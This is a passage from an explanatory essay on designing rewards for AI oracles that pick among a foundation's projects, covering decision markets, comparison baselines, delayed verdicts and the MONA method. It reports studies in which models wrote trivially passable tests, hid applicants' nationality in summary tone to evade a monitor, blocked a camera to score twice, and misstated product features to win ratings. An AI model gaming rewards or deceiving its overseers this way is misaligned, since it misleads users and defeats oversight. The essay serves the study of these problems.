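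However, in seven years out of a hundred the foundation must fund a project it believes to be inferior. That is tolerable if the staff have screened the list well, but much less so for a government choosing how to respond to an epidemic, and forecasters may not believe that the government would go through with it. Eight forecasts also contain more information than one choice, about 28 bits in total if each forecast is a score to the nearest ten.

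*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) later showed how to run a decision market by trading securities, with the same expected payoffs as the version based on scores. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated software agents that each hold part of the relevant information and learn from such payments. The agents repeatedly choose an option and see only that option's result. An oracle that learns from its rewards is in much the same position, though its rounds are far fewer and slower.

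### Two forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) offers an alternative to random choice. It uses two or more forecasters and rewards each one with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, whatever one gains the other loses. For each action, the decision maker believes whichever forecast is more favourable, then takes the action that looks best.

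Suppose two forecasters both know the true chances in the solar and wind example, 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. If one claims that wind has no chance, the company believes the other and chooses wind, and the liar loses an average of 0.32 to its honest rival. If it instead exaggerates solar's chance to 2/3, the company chooses solar, but the liar loses an average of 2/9. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the company towards a more predictable action, because its rival's score rises by the same amount.

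Hudson proves that when the forecasters have the same information, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, that is, whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. The forecasts for that action are honest, and neither forecaster gains by lying about the other actions. He also proves that only zero-sum rules can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others.

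He tested the idea on small neural networks with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision maker. Networks trained only on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action were very accurate, but their forecasts across all actions improved early and then got sharply worse, and the decision maker's results levelled off. With zero-sum scores, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed the steering from networks that had already learned it. The experiment supports the theory in a very simple setting. The theorem does not cover forecasters with different information.

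Hudson objects to rewarding an adviser with a share of the result because somebody must first specify a utility function, a complete account of how good every possible outcome would be. Oesterheld replies that nobody has to write one in advance, because people only have to put a number on the single outcome that occurred. Hudson's method doesn't require that number, but people must compare the forecasts for all the actions and decide which they like best. A full forecast of a project's consequences is enormous, and forecasters would gain by finding actions whose forecasts merely look good.

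That reply fits Dai's proposal well, since the judges never see a forecast and only have to score one year's events. But people who read forecasts may notice a disaster before they act, whereas judges notice it afterwards. Under Dai's scheme, the oracle avoids a disastrous project only because it predicts a low score from the judges. The choice still depends on the judges' values, although nobody has written them down.

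Oesterheld also suggested dividing the work between two advisers. One recommends an action and earns a share of the result, and the other forecasts that result and earns a reward for accuracy. Neither has a reason to lie, even if they know different things. The foundation could use a second oracle this way to help it plan for project 5, provided it had already committed to funding the project. The forecast could still influence how the project went.

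Another difficulty with forecasts is that somebody must decide which outcomes they should distinguish. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to replace its old software. The firm values the results at 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major failure. The old software has chances of 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% of these results, and the new software 45%, 30%, 5% and 20%. The old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.6 against 7.45. But if the forecast mentions only "success" and "failure", and the firm values each at the average of the results it covers, the new software appears better, at 7.75 against 7.4. The forecast is accurate, but it doesn't show that the new software's failures are mostly major.

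Hudson and colleagues prove that no rule for rewarding a single adviser can reliably make it choose the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant to the decision. Two advisers can do it if the second may split the first one's outcomes into narrower ones and wins points from the first whenever the split changes the decision. An outcome reward avoids this problem because the judges can take account of a major failure once it happens, even if nobody thought to list it beforehand.

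### Ranks, wins and margins

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested several rewards for a low-bandwidth oracle, and the theory of paid advice is a useful test of them. For the stock-picking question, Armstrong and O'Rourke turn the chosen stock's rank into a reward between 0 and 1:

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of entries on the list and r is the rank of the entry the oracle named. Among 1,000 stocks, first place earns 1, last place earns 0, and the reward falls by 1/999 with each place down the ranking.

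This reward suits somebody who cares about rank, but most investors care about money. Suppose one stock always rises 10% and always finishes 100th. Another has an even chance of quadrupling and finishing first, or of staying flat and finishing 500th. The oracle's reward is 0.90 for naming the steady stock and averages 0.75 for naming the other, so the oracle names the steady stock, even though the other has an average return of 150%.

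An action's rank usually can't be calculated, because the foundation would have to carry out all eight projects to find it. The contest entry about companies that run prisons avoids this by using the measured result itself. Its author, alastair JL, set the reward at minus the average harm-weighted reoffending rate, so a perfect score is zero. This reward has the right form if reoffending is all that matters. However, the entry counts only the prisoners of the company the oracle names, so the oracle could earn the highest reward by naming a company that already holds the least dangerous prisoners, even if that company doesn't run its prisons any better. Counting everyone the decision affects would remove that advantage.

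Armstrong preferred to measure the chosen project against a comparison action, a second project that people draw at random from the list and also carry out. In *Contest*, the oracle earns its reward if the judges think its project did better than the random one. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the reward depends on how much better it did. His two versions can lead the oracle to choose different projects.

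Suppose project S always scores 60, and project T scores 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so T averages 70. For simplicity, suppose the comparison project always scores 50.

| Reward | Expected reward for S | Expected reward for T | Project the oracle names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 60 | 70 | T |
| 1 for beating the comparison, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.7 | S |
| The score minus the comparison's score | 10 | 20 | T |

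The win-or-lose reward favours S because S always wins, and winning by ten points earns as much as winning by fifty. A pass mark of 50 would have the same effect.

T is the right choice only if the points measure what the foundation cares about. A foundation may reasonably prefer S if it feels that a result scoring 100 is only a little better than one scoring 60, but then the judges should score the two closer together. On a properly spaced scale, the foundation would be indifferent between a certain 60 and a 60% chance of 100 with a 40% chance of 0. Judges who rate projects from 0 to 100 are unlikely to space their scores this way unless somebody explains it to them.

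The comparison's score will normally vary too, which changes what a win-or-lose reward encourages. A project that scores *x* wins with probability F(*x*), the share of comparison projects that score less than *x*. The oracle therefore maximises the average of F(*x*) instead of the average of *x*. If the comparison scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, F(*x*) is just *x*/100, and the oracle correctly names T. If they follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, S wins 84% of the time and T only 70%. The oracle then has almost no reason to look for an outstanding project, because improving a project from 80 to 100 raises its chance of winning by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while improving it from 50 to 60 raises it by 34 percentage points.

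A win-or-lose reward can also encourage gambles if the oracle knows what it has to beat. Suppose the foundation draws the comparison project first, takes it off the list and tells the oracle which project it is. If that project always scores 65, S can never win. A project that has a 10% chance of scoring 70 and otherwise scores 0 wins 10% of the time, so the reward favors it over S even though its average score is only 7. The foundation should therefore draw the comparison project only after the oracle has answered.

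Win-or-lose rewards are attractive because judges may find it much easier to say which of two projects went better than to give each a number. Judges could also say how large the gap was, for instance on a scale from −10 to 10. This would keep some of that ease and bring the reward closer to a difference in scores.

### What a comparison is good for

Subtracting the comparison's score does not change which project the oracle chooses, as long as the choice does not affect that score. Every project's expected reward then falls by the same amount. If the foundation draws the comparison from the seven projects that the oracle did not name, the amount varies a little, because naming a good project removes it from the draw. This multiplies the gaps between projects' expected rewards by 8/7 but leaves their order unchanged.

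An oracle that can forecast the average results doesn't need a comparison, because the plain score already has the right form. The comparison is useful when the oracle has to learn from its rewards, because it removes luck that affects both projects. Suppose general conditions in a given year move all scores up or down with a standard deviation of 20, and each project's own luck has a standard deviation of 10. The variance of a project's score is then 400 + 100 = 500. Subtracting the comparison score removes the 400, but adds 100 for the comparison project's own luck and another 100 if the projects in the draw differ in quality by a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the reward falls to 300, so the oracle needs roughly 40% fewer episodes to learn the same amount.

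But each episode now requires two projects, so the foundation funds about 20% more projects for the same amount of learning. That may be worthwhile when every episode takes a year. If general conditions varied with a standard deviation of 30, the comparison would cut the variance from 1,000 to 300, and the foundation would need both fewer years and fewer projects.

The comparison also adds a little risk. A comparison drawn from the whole list is itself a random pick, so the bound on expected harm rises from *N* to *N* + 1 times the expected harm of one random pick, provided the two projects do not make each other more harmful. For the foundation, it rises from eight times to nine.

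People cannot always try every option and compare the results. A city, for example, cannot both evacuate a district and leave everyone at home. But people can sometimes work out afterwards how an action they did not take would have turned out. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that values a recommended action against an outside event, whether or not anyone followed the recommendation. The score gives an adviser a reason to be honest as long as the advice does not affect the event. A flood meets this condition because evacuating people does not change where the water goes. Once planners know which streets flooded, they can estimate how each of a dozen evacuation plans would have done and rank them, but nobody can do the same for seven research projects that never took place.

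### When one project affects the other

The difference rule fails if the oracle's choice can change the comparison's score. Suppose project H would score 55 but would hire away the comparison project's best staff, cutting that project's score from 50 to 20. The oracle would earn 35 for naming H, 20 for T and 10 for S, so it names H, even though H and the comparison project would together score only 75, while T and the comparison project would score 120. A win-or-lose reward has the same flaw, since the oracle can win by naming a project that lowers the comparison's score.

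Conversely, a project that helps the comparison looks worse than it is. If a team would score 80 but publish free tools that raised the comparison from 50 to 75, its difference would fall from 30 to 5. The oracle would name T instead, and the foundation would lose the best project on its list.

The difference rule gives the oracle what *Decision Scoring Rules* calls a short position in the comparison project, so the oracle gains when that project does badly. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their theory to several experts and conclude that, in general, no expert should be able to profit from the failure of the client's project. The foundation has paid for both projects and wants both to succeed. A reward that falls when the comparison project succeeds therefore conflicts with the foundation's aims whenever the oracle can influence that success.

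This gives the foundation a reason to choose a comparison that the named project cannot affect, such as a similar project in another country with separate staff and donors. That comparison would not be a random entry from the same list, but it could still cancel out some of the shared luck. The foundation could also subtract the average score from earlier years, which the oracle cannot change, though that would not correct for a good or bad year. If neither is practical, the judges can score the combined results of both projects. That removes the incentive to sabotage, but it counts the shared luck twice instead of cancelling it.

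### Answers that change the result

Naming an entry also changes how that entry turns out. Suppose that without an answer from the oracle, stock A would rise 8% and stock B 6%, and that investors push whichever stock it names up another five percentage points. A would then rise 13% if named, beating B's 6%, and B would rise 11% if named, beating A's 8%. Either answer earns the top rank, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to name the stock that would have done better without its answer.

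Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". In their definition, *o* is the oracle's answer, *L* is the list, ∅ is a blank answer, and R(*o*′) is the reward that goes with entry *o*′. A question is top answer preserving if

arg max E(R(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = arg max E(R(*o*′)),

where "arg max" picks out the entry *o*′ in *L* with the highest expected reward. On the left is the entry that would do best if the oracle said nothing. On the right is the one that does best once people have read the oracle's answer and reacted to it. The answer may change how well the entries do, but it must not change which of them comes first. The two stocks fail this test, because naming B puts B ahead of A. If A would have risen 15% without an answer, they would pass.

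The definition is designed to protect forecasts from self-confirmation, which can distort them badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the problem with a small neural network that predicted company profits. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network worked as a counterfactual oracle and learned only from cases in which nobody saw its answer. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong. A network that learned from the published cases would have moved towards 10.5, the one prediction that comes true when people read it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). That is 75% more than the company would have made if nobody had seen a prediction.

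Questions about actions usually fail the test, or the test makes no sense for them. If the oracle gives a blank answer, the foundation funds nothing, and there is no best project to preserve. This matters much less than it does for a forecast, because the foundation wants to know which project will turn out best if funded on the oracle's advice, and the reward depends on that result.

Suppose project P would score 70 if the staff picked it themselves, and 72 if people knew that the oracle had picked it. Project Q depends on volunteers and would score 60 without the oracle's endorsement, but 85 with it. P is the better project in itself, but the foundation is better off if the oracle picks Q, because it gets a project that scores 85 instead of 72.

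The extra 25 points have to be a net gain, though. If Q's volunteers came from other charities that now cannot do their work, the judges should count that loss, which they will miss if they look only at Q. Q's score is also a poor guide for other foundations, because one that copied the choice without an oracle's endorsement would get 60, when it could have had 70 from P.

An endorsement also distorts comparisons, because the random project does not get one. The foundation can make the comparison fair by keeping the oracle's choice secret from the project teams, the donors and the public. P would then score 70 and Q 60, so the oracle would name P. But the foundation would end up with a project worth 70 when it could have had one worth 85.

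## Waiting for the results

Armstrong's contest rule requires the oracle to get its reward by the end of the episode, even if people have to estimate it. The foundation therefore has to set a date for the verdict before it knows which project will be judged. Suppose its list includes proposals to drill cheap wells, serve school meals and train nurses. The wells supply many villages in the first year, but in the third year arsenic in the water makes people ill. The nurses achieve little until they qualify.

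| When the judges score | Wells | School meals | Nurse training | Project the oracle names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 80 | 60 | 40 | Wells |
| After 3 years | 5 | 60 | 55 | School meals |
| After 10 years | 5 | 60 | 90 | Nurse training |

If the results are judged after one year, an oracle will still choose the wells even if it foresees the arsenic. It needs no hostile motive to do so, because nothing that happens in year three affects its reward. Judging early also undervalues the nurses, whose benefits come late. One entrant in *Contest* proposed an oracle that would pick the passage of an AI safety plan most worth studying, and would be rewarded according to how much progress researchers felt they had made after perhaps three months. The entrant conceded that this would reward apparent rather than actual insight.

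*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train chatbots that give advice, proves a limit on how much an early verdict can miss. The proof assumes that each period's value lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, and that people discount later periods at a constant rate. If they discount by 5% a year, a verdict after *n* years can miss up to 0.95ⁿ of the largest possible difference between two projects, which is 95% after one year, 60% after ten and 10% after 45. If they discount by 20% a year, it can miss up to 11% after ten years. These are worst cases, and most projects have some of their effects earlier. But the limit is weak for people who care about the distant future, because they discount it less.

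A later verdict also has disadvantages. The foundation learns more slowly, and unrelated events have more time to make a good choice hard to tell from a bad one. The project also has more time to affect the reward. After ten years, some of the judges may have worked for the nurse training scheme or may owe their careers to it.

The score may also never come. If the arsenic scandal bankrupts the foundation in year four, nobody will be there to enter one in year ten. Dai raised a similar worry in *Contest* about oracles that predict crimes, since they would gain nothing by predicting a crime that destroyed the mechanism for rewarding them. Another commenter suggested giving the oracle a pessimistic reward at the start and correcting it later if people still could. Dai replied that this might work for an oracle programmed to care about its reward signal, but not for one that learns from experience,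 which would learn only from cases where the mechanism survived. In the foundation's case, the training data would contain no projects that had ruined their funders unless an outside body entered a zero for each one.

### A longer follow-up

The simplest remedy is to leave a gap between the end of the action and the verdict. In the prison entry in *Contest*, prisoners are released over four years and the verdict comes after eight, so even someone released on the last day of year four could reoffend at any time in the four years before the verdict.

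This works if most of the harm appears within the follow-up period, which is plausible for reoffending but much less so for arsenic poisoning or basic research. The entry also lets a company appear to do better simply by releasing most of its prisoners late, because a prisoner released on the first day has eight years to reoffend and one released at the end of year four has only four. Counting each prisoner's offences for exactly four years after release would fix this without delaying the verdict.

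The same entrant suggested a version that uses an insurance company instead of an oracle. The company would receive a fixed sum for each offender, recommend a prison, and pay for any later imprisonment if the person reoffended. The sum would be 1.03 times the expected cost, which leaves the company a small margin. This version needs no cut-off date because the insurer pays whenever the costs arise. But it depends on an adviser with a lasting stake in the results, and the oracle is supposed to have nothing at stake once its episode ends.

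### Forecasting the late result from early signs

Economists and doctors often need to know the long-term effect of a policy or treatment before they can observe it. In cancer studies, for example, researchers may use tumour size as a stand-in for the risk of death. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one forecast of the late result. They use older data that contain both to fit a formula that predicts the late result from the early measurements. They then apply the formula to the early measurements from a new trial and compare the forecasts for people who received the treatment with those for people who did not.

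They tried this on a job-training experiment at several sites in California. Employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is, were 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. An early forecast can be more precise than the later result because it leaves out much of the luck that accumulates in between.

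*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method:

- Nothing hidden affects both who gets the treatment in the new trial and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
- The treatment affects the late result only in ways that show up in the early measurements, so once people know those measurements, knowing who received the treatment tells them nothing more.
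- The link between early measurements and late results is the same in the new trial as in the older data.

The second assumption often fails. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that it can fail even if the early measurements capture every route from the treatment to the late result, because a hidden factor may influence both the early measurements and the late result. Suppose well-managed projects in the past tended to do well after one year and after ten. The formula will then predict later success from a high one-year score, but a project that isn't well managed can get a high one-year score by spending all its money at once. At worst, the treatment improves the early measurements but makes the late result worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a change to a website can increase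 use in the short term but drive people away later.

Companies rely heavily on such forecasts. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, describes the simplest kind, an "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on some measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure. A conversion like this would not help the foundation. If past projects suggest that a one-year score of *x* leads to a ten-year score of 20 + 0.6*x*, the forecasts are 68 for the wells, 56 for the meals and 44 for the nurses. The order is the same as before, so the oracle still chooses the wells.

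A second measurement can change the ranking. If inspectors test the villages' water, and past projects scored 10 points lower in the long run for each failed test, five failed tests lower the forecast for the wells from 68 to 18. This works only if the foundation thought to test the water and its records include enough projects with contaminated water to show how much it matters.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a forecast of this kind to decide which customers should receive which treatment, and checked it against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. Choosing treatments directly by revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that,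 in Netflix experiments, forecasts identified enough of the worthwhile changes to make shorter tests a better use of time than longer, more reliable ones.

These results are encouraging for decisions that resemble many earlier ones. But the companies had plenty of data on small changes of familiar kinds, and nobody was searching for a change that would fool the formula. An oracle rewarded by the formula would be searching for one, whether or not it meant any harm. As in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, the formula may badly overrate the highest-scoring entry. The formula therefore has to work for the most misleading project on the list, not just on average.

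### Settling only some of the questions

A *Contest* entrant called sandfort proposed avoiding most of the waiting by combining the low-bandwidth oracle with the counterfactual one. Suppose a chance device hides the oracle's answer one time in ten. The other nine times, the oracle gets a reward of zero, the episode ends at once, and the foundation reads the answer and funds the project it names. When the answer is hidden, the foundation picks a project at random, funds it, and waits for the results. If the hidden answer matches the project picked, the oracle's reward is the project's score. If not, sandfort set the reward at minus infinity.

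Setting the reward for a mismatch to minus infinity does not work. Whatever the oracle names, there is a seven-in-eight chance that the lottery draws something else, so every answer has an expected reward of minus infinity and the oracle has no reason to prefer one to another. Any finite number solves this. If a mismatch earns zero, the expected reward for naming a project is its expected score times 1/10 times 1/8, or one-eightieth of that score. Naming a project expected to score 70 then has an expected reward of 0.875, and naming one expected to score 60 has an expected reward of 0.75, so the oracle prefers the project with the higher expected score.

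The scheme needs a verdict on only one question in ten, so the foundation can wait ten years for it. The judges also score a project chosen by lottery, so they cannot be swayed by knowing that a superhuman adviser picked it.

In return, the foundation must fund a random project one year in ten. If scores on the list have a standard deviation of 10, the best of eight projects averages 14 points more than a random one, so the scheme loses an average of about 1.4 points a year. The foundation also has to accept the lottery's choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and answer for a world in which people had read the second one's advice.

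sandfort did not think that this oracle would be any safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth one, and the arithmetic supports that view. Suppose that carrying out project 3 would let someone set the oracle's reward to its maximum. The oracle does best to name project 3, because that answer pays extremely well whenever the lottery happens to draw it. The nine times in ten that people read the answer, they then carry out project 3 themselves.

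The scheme is also a poor way to teach an oracle, because only one question in eighty produces a reward that depends on how well the named project did. The operators could learn more by training the oracle to predict the score of whichever project the lottery drew, but they would still get only one result for every ten questions.

### Asking better-informed forecasters

Instead of waiting ten years, people could wait one year and then ask forecasters how the project is likely to turn out. One *Contest* entry suggested this for an oracle that drafts nuclear arms agreements. If the aim was to reduce risk, the reward could be the change in the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. By then, the forecasters would have seen how governments reacted to the agreement, which nobody knew when the oracle wrote it.

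Paying forecasters for accuracy gives them a reason to be careful and honest, but on a ten-year question they would wait ten years for the money. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays forecasters without anyone checking the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own probability that the answer is yes. After each forecast there is a fixed chance that the market closes. If that chance is 10%, the market gets ten forecasts on average. The last forecast then takes the place of the true answer, and earlier forecasters earn money for moving the market towards it. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

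If the final probability is *r*, and a forecaster changed the market's probability from *p* to *q*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.09 if it returns to 50%. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything.

Later forecasters read the earlier forecasts, so a forecaster may gain by exaggerating, which can push the final forecast towards the same extreme. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this incentive disappears once enough people with information of their own come afterwards, because their information outweighs the exaggeration. Honesty is then each forecaster's best strategy if the others are honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs, and hold pieces of information that are independent of one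 another given the true answer. It also assumes that none of those pieces is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

There is little evidence that real people behave this way, and Srinivasan and colleagues themselves describe tests of related methods as limited and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, and the market's predictions later proved correct for about 75% of the findings. But the traders had believed that the replication results would decide their pay, so this is not evidence for markets that pay out without waiting for real results. The same review compares an ordinary market that pays out on its own final price to a bubble, because nothing outside the market determines what the price should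 be.

Another weakness of using this design for the oracle is that it relies on the last forecaster knowing more than the earlier ones. That is reasonable when each forecast reveals what its author knows, but the oracle only names a number from 1 to 8. If it knows about the arsenic, its answer doesn't reveal it, and a year later the forecasters may still know less about the wells than the oracle did at the start. The oracle's reward then depends on what the forecasters believe about year ten, and it will choose the wells if it expects the forecasters to miss the danger.

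The market also handles only yes-or-no questions. Asking whether a project will eventually score at least 60 would give the oracle a pass mark, with the usual drawbacks. The foundation could instead run ten markets, on whether the score will reach 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and use the sum of the probabilities to estimate the expected score. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that forecasts of rare, extreme outcomes may be unreliable, and those outcomes matter most when a project could do great harm.

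### How many results would the oracle need?

So far we have assumed that the oracle already forecasts well and needs only the right incentive. If it had to learn to forecast from the foundation's results, the wait would be hopelessly long.

Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 20, and the oracle has to learn that health projects score 5 points more on average than education projects. The standard formula for the number of results needed from each kind is

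*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 250.

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. The foundation therefore needs about 500 results in all, which would take 500 years at one a year. If each result took ten years and the foundation ran only one episode at a time, it would take 5,000 years.

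Larger differences take fewer results to detect. A 10-point difference needs 63 results of each kind and a 20-point difference needs 16, but collecting even those 16 of each kind would take more than 30 years. If early indicators reduced the standard error by 35%, as in the Californian experiment, 500 results would become about 210, because the number needed falls with the square of the standard error. Short episodes help much more. Armstrong and O'Rourke's stock question runs for a week, which would give 500 results in less than ten years. A hundred foundations that shared their results could collect 500 in five years, though running many oracles during the same wait creates other problems.

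These figures also understate the difficulty of the foundation's task, because it has to choose among eight particular proposals rather than between two broad kinds. Each proposal is different, and none comes up 250 times. The oracle's skill must therefore come mostly from other sources, such as what it has read about the world or past decisions whose results people already know.

Operators can avoid the wait by using past decisions, whose results are already known. They can show the oracle the proposals a foundation received fifteen years ago, ask it to choose, and score its choice the same day using ten years of results. *ReLiveGym* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents over weeks of replayed events. After each simulated day, a program gives the agent a note listing its past commitments, how things turned out, and statistics such as its number of false alarms. In another arrangement, three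 agents start together, and each day the system accepts only the commitments of the agent that has done best so far. The researchers also had a model rewrite the agents' supporting code based on the results, but this helped only when the rewriting model was strong, and it used up their budget.

Such notes would conflict with the oracle's reset. The operators could allow them during training on old decisions, then clear them before a real question.

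Records of old decisions are also incomplete. If a foundation funded one of eight proposals, it has no results for the other seven. An untrained oracle that chose more or less at random would match the funded project one time in eight, so the operators would need about 4,000 past decisions to get 500 usable scores. Because the funded projects are the ones the staff already liked, an oracle trained on them would learn little about the kinds of project that staff tend to reject, which is where a better adviser could help most.

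A modern AI model may also have read about the results during its earlier training. If so, it will seem to predict results that it is only remembering. Operators can avoid this by using decisions whose results came out after the model's training data ends, but then they are again limited to results that took months to appear, rather than ten years.

### Approval in advance

Another way to avoid the wait is to give the reward before anything happens. The oracle names a project, and an overseer studies the proposal and scores how good the choice looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that this method, foresight approval, is safer than rewarding results.

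MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacks. These are plans in which two or more steps, none of them sufficient alone, together earn a high reward for something the designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits early steps with the rewards that follow them. MONA rewards each step separately. The AI picks the action that maximises *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The AI can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

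Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, tested MONA in three settings.

- In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An automatic rater checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high but its programs were bad. With MONA the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.
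- In the second, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
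- The third was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box, unless the agent blocked its view, in which case the agent could score twice.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports figures from the DeepMind team's released data for a neural network playing the third game. The network blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA. With MONA, it did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

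That success relied on a perfect overseer, which the researchers could supply because they knew the best strategy. Heath replaced this overseer with simple models that had learned from examples to recognise good and bad play. In the best run, the network never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the network may have been too poorly trained to cheat. The runs show that an imperfect overseer can be much less useful than a perfect one, but they don't show that using an imperfect overseer is safe.

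In one experiment on the loan task, the DeepMind team based the reward on an outcome instead of a rater's opinion of the summary. They gave the summary to a second model, which they no longer trained, and rewarded the first model according to how good the second model's loan decision was. The first model still took only one step and got its reward straight away, but it went back to hiding the nationality in the tone of its summary, because this influenced the second model's decision.

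Dai's oracle is in a similar position. It takes one step, other people take all the later ones, and its reward depends on the outcome. The three-bit limit means the oracle can only name a number, so it can't hide a message in prose as the loan model did. But it could still choose a project because of how the project will affect the people who carry it out or score it.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. Predicting how much it would help the AI is somewhat less safe, and handing that prediction to a betting market or a research team is less safe again. Simulating the consequences is riskier still. The least safe method, which Dai's proposal uses, is to carry out the whole plan and reward the result, which gives up all of MONA's protection.

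They admit that the protection has a drawback. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down. The foundation wants an oracle for a similar reason, to find projects that look dull or odd but will succeed.

Foresight approval makes the oracle almost pointless when the list has only eight projects. Overseers who can rate the project it names can also rate the other seven and fund the best one themselves. The oracle becomes useful when the list is too long for overseers to rate every project. With 1,000 proposals, it could name the one that a research team would rate highest after a month's study, and the team would have to study only that one. The oracle would get its reward after a month instead of a year, and the foundation could turn the project down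 before spending money on it.

MONA also doesn't protect against a single harmful step that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately. A project that takes a year and fills forty pages is a very large step, so the foundation relies on its staff to screen the list properly, whichever kind of reward it uses.

### Simulated hindsight

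Liang and colleagues at Princeton University draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the chatbot study. Companies usually train chatbots on ratings that people give immediately after a conversation, before they know whether the advice was good. A chatbot can then earn a high rating by raising false hopes. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also argues that immediate judgements can mislead when the consequences come later.

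In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated shopper who could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper could not. A larger language model played the shopper and also worked out what happened after the purchase. Buying a product that did not meet the shopper's needs scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have been suitable.

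The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given once the shopper knew whether the purchase was suitable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first version received an average rating of 0.97, but its shoppers' true benefit averaged −0.71. It had learned to claim, for instance, that a television had a feature it lacked. The second version received an average rating of only 0.41, but its shoppers' true benefit averaged +0.18.

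They then tested two chatbots on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. Satisfaction immediately after the conversation was nearly the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. Once people learned what they had bought, satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first but was 3.71 for the second. The share of people who regretted their decision was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

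The consequences in training were simulated, so nobody had to wait for them. The simulation didn't have to be very good, either. The true benefit was still +0.12 when the small chatbot's own underlying model ran the simulation. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator does not see the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can influence it or change its mistakes.

This argument only partly carries over to a list of actions. The oracle cannot persuade the simulator here either, but it chooses which project the simulator assesses, and it will tend to choose one that the simulator overrates. Suppose the eight projects' true scores and the simulator's errors both have a standard deviation of 10. The project with the best simulated score will look about 20 points better than average but will be only about 10 points better. With a perfect simulator, the gain would be 14 points.

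Losing four points to save ten years is worthwhile if the errors are random, but not if the simulator is most likely to be wrong about the dangerous projects. If it has no information about arsenic, for example, it will show the judges ten good years in the villages. Simulating a purchase is also far easier than simulating a decade of public health, and Liang and colleagues accept that long, complicated processes will need more than a simple simulation.

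The oracle must not write the simulation, even if it knows a lot about the next ten years, because the judges would then read pages of its text.

### Results now and a forecast of the rest

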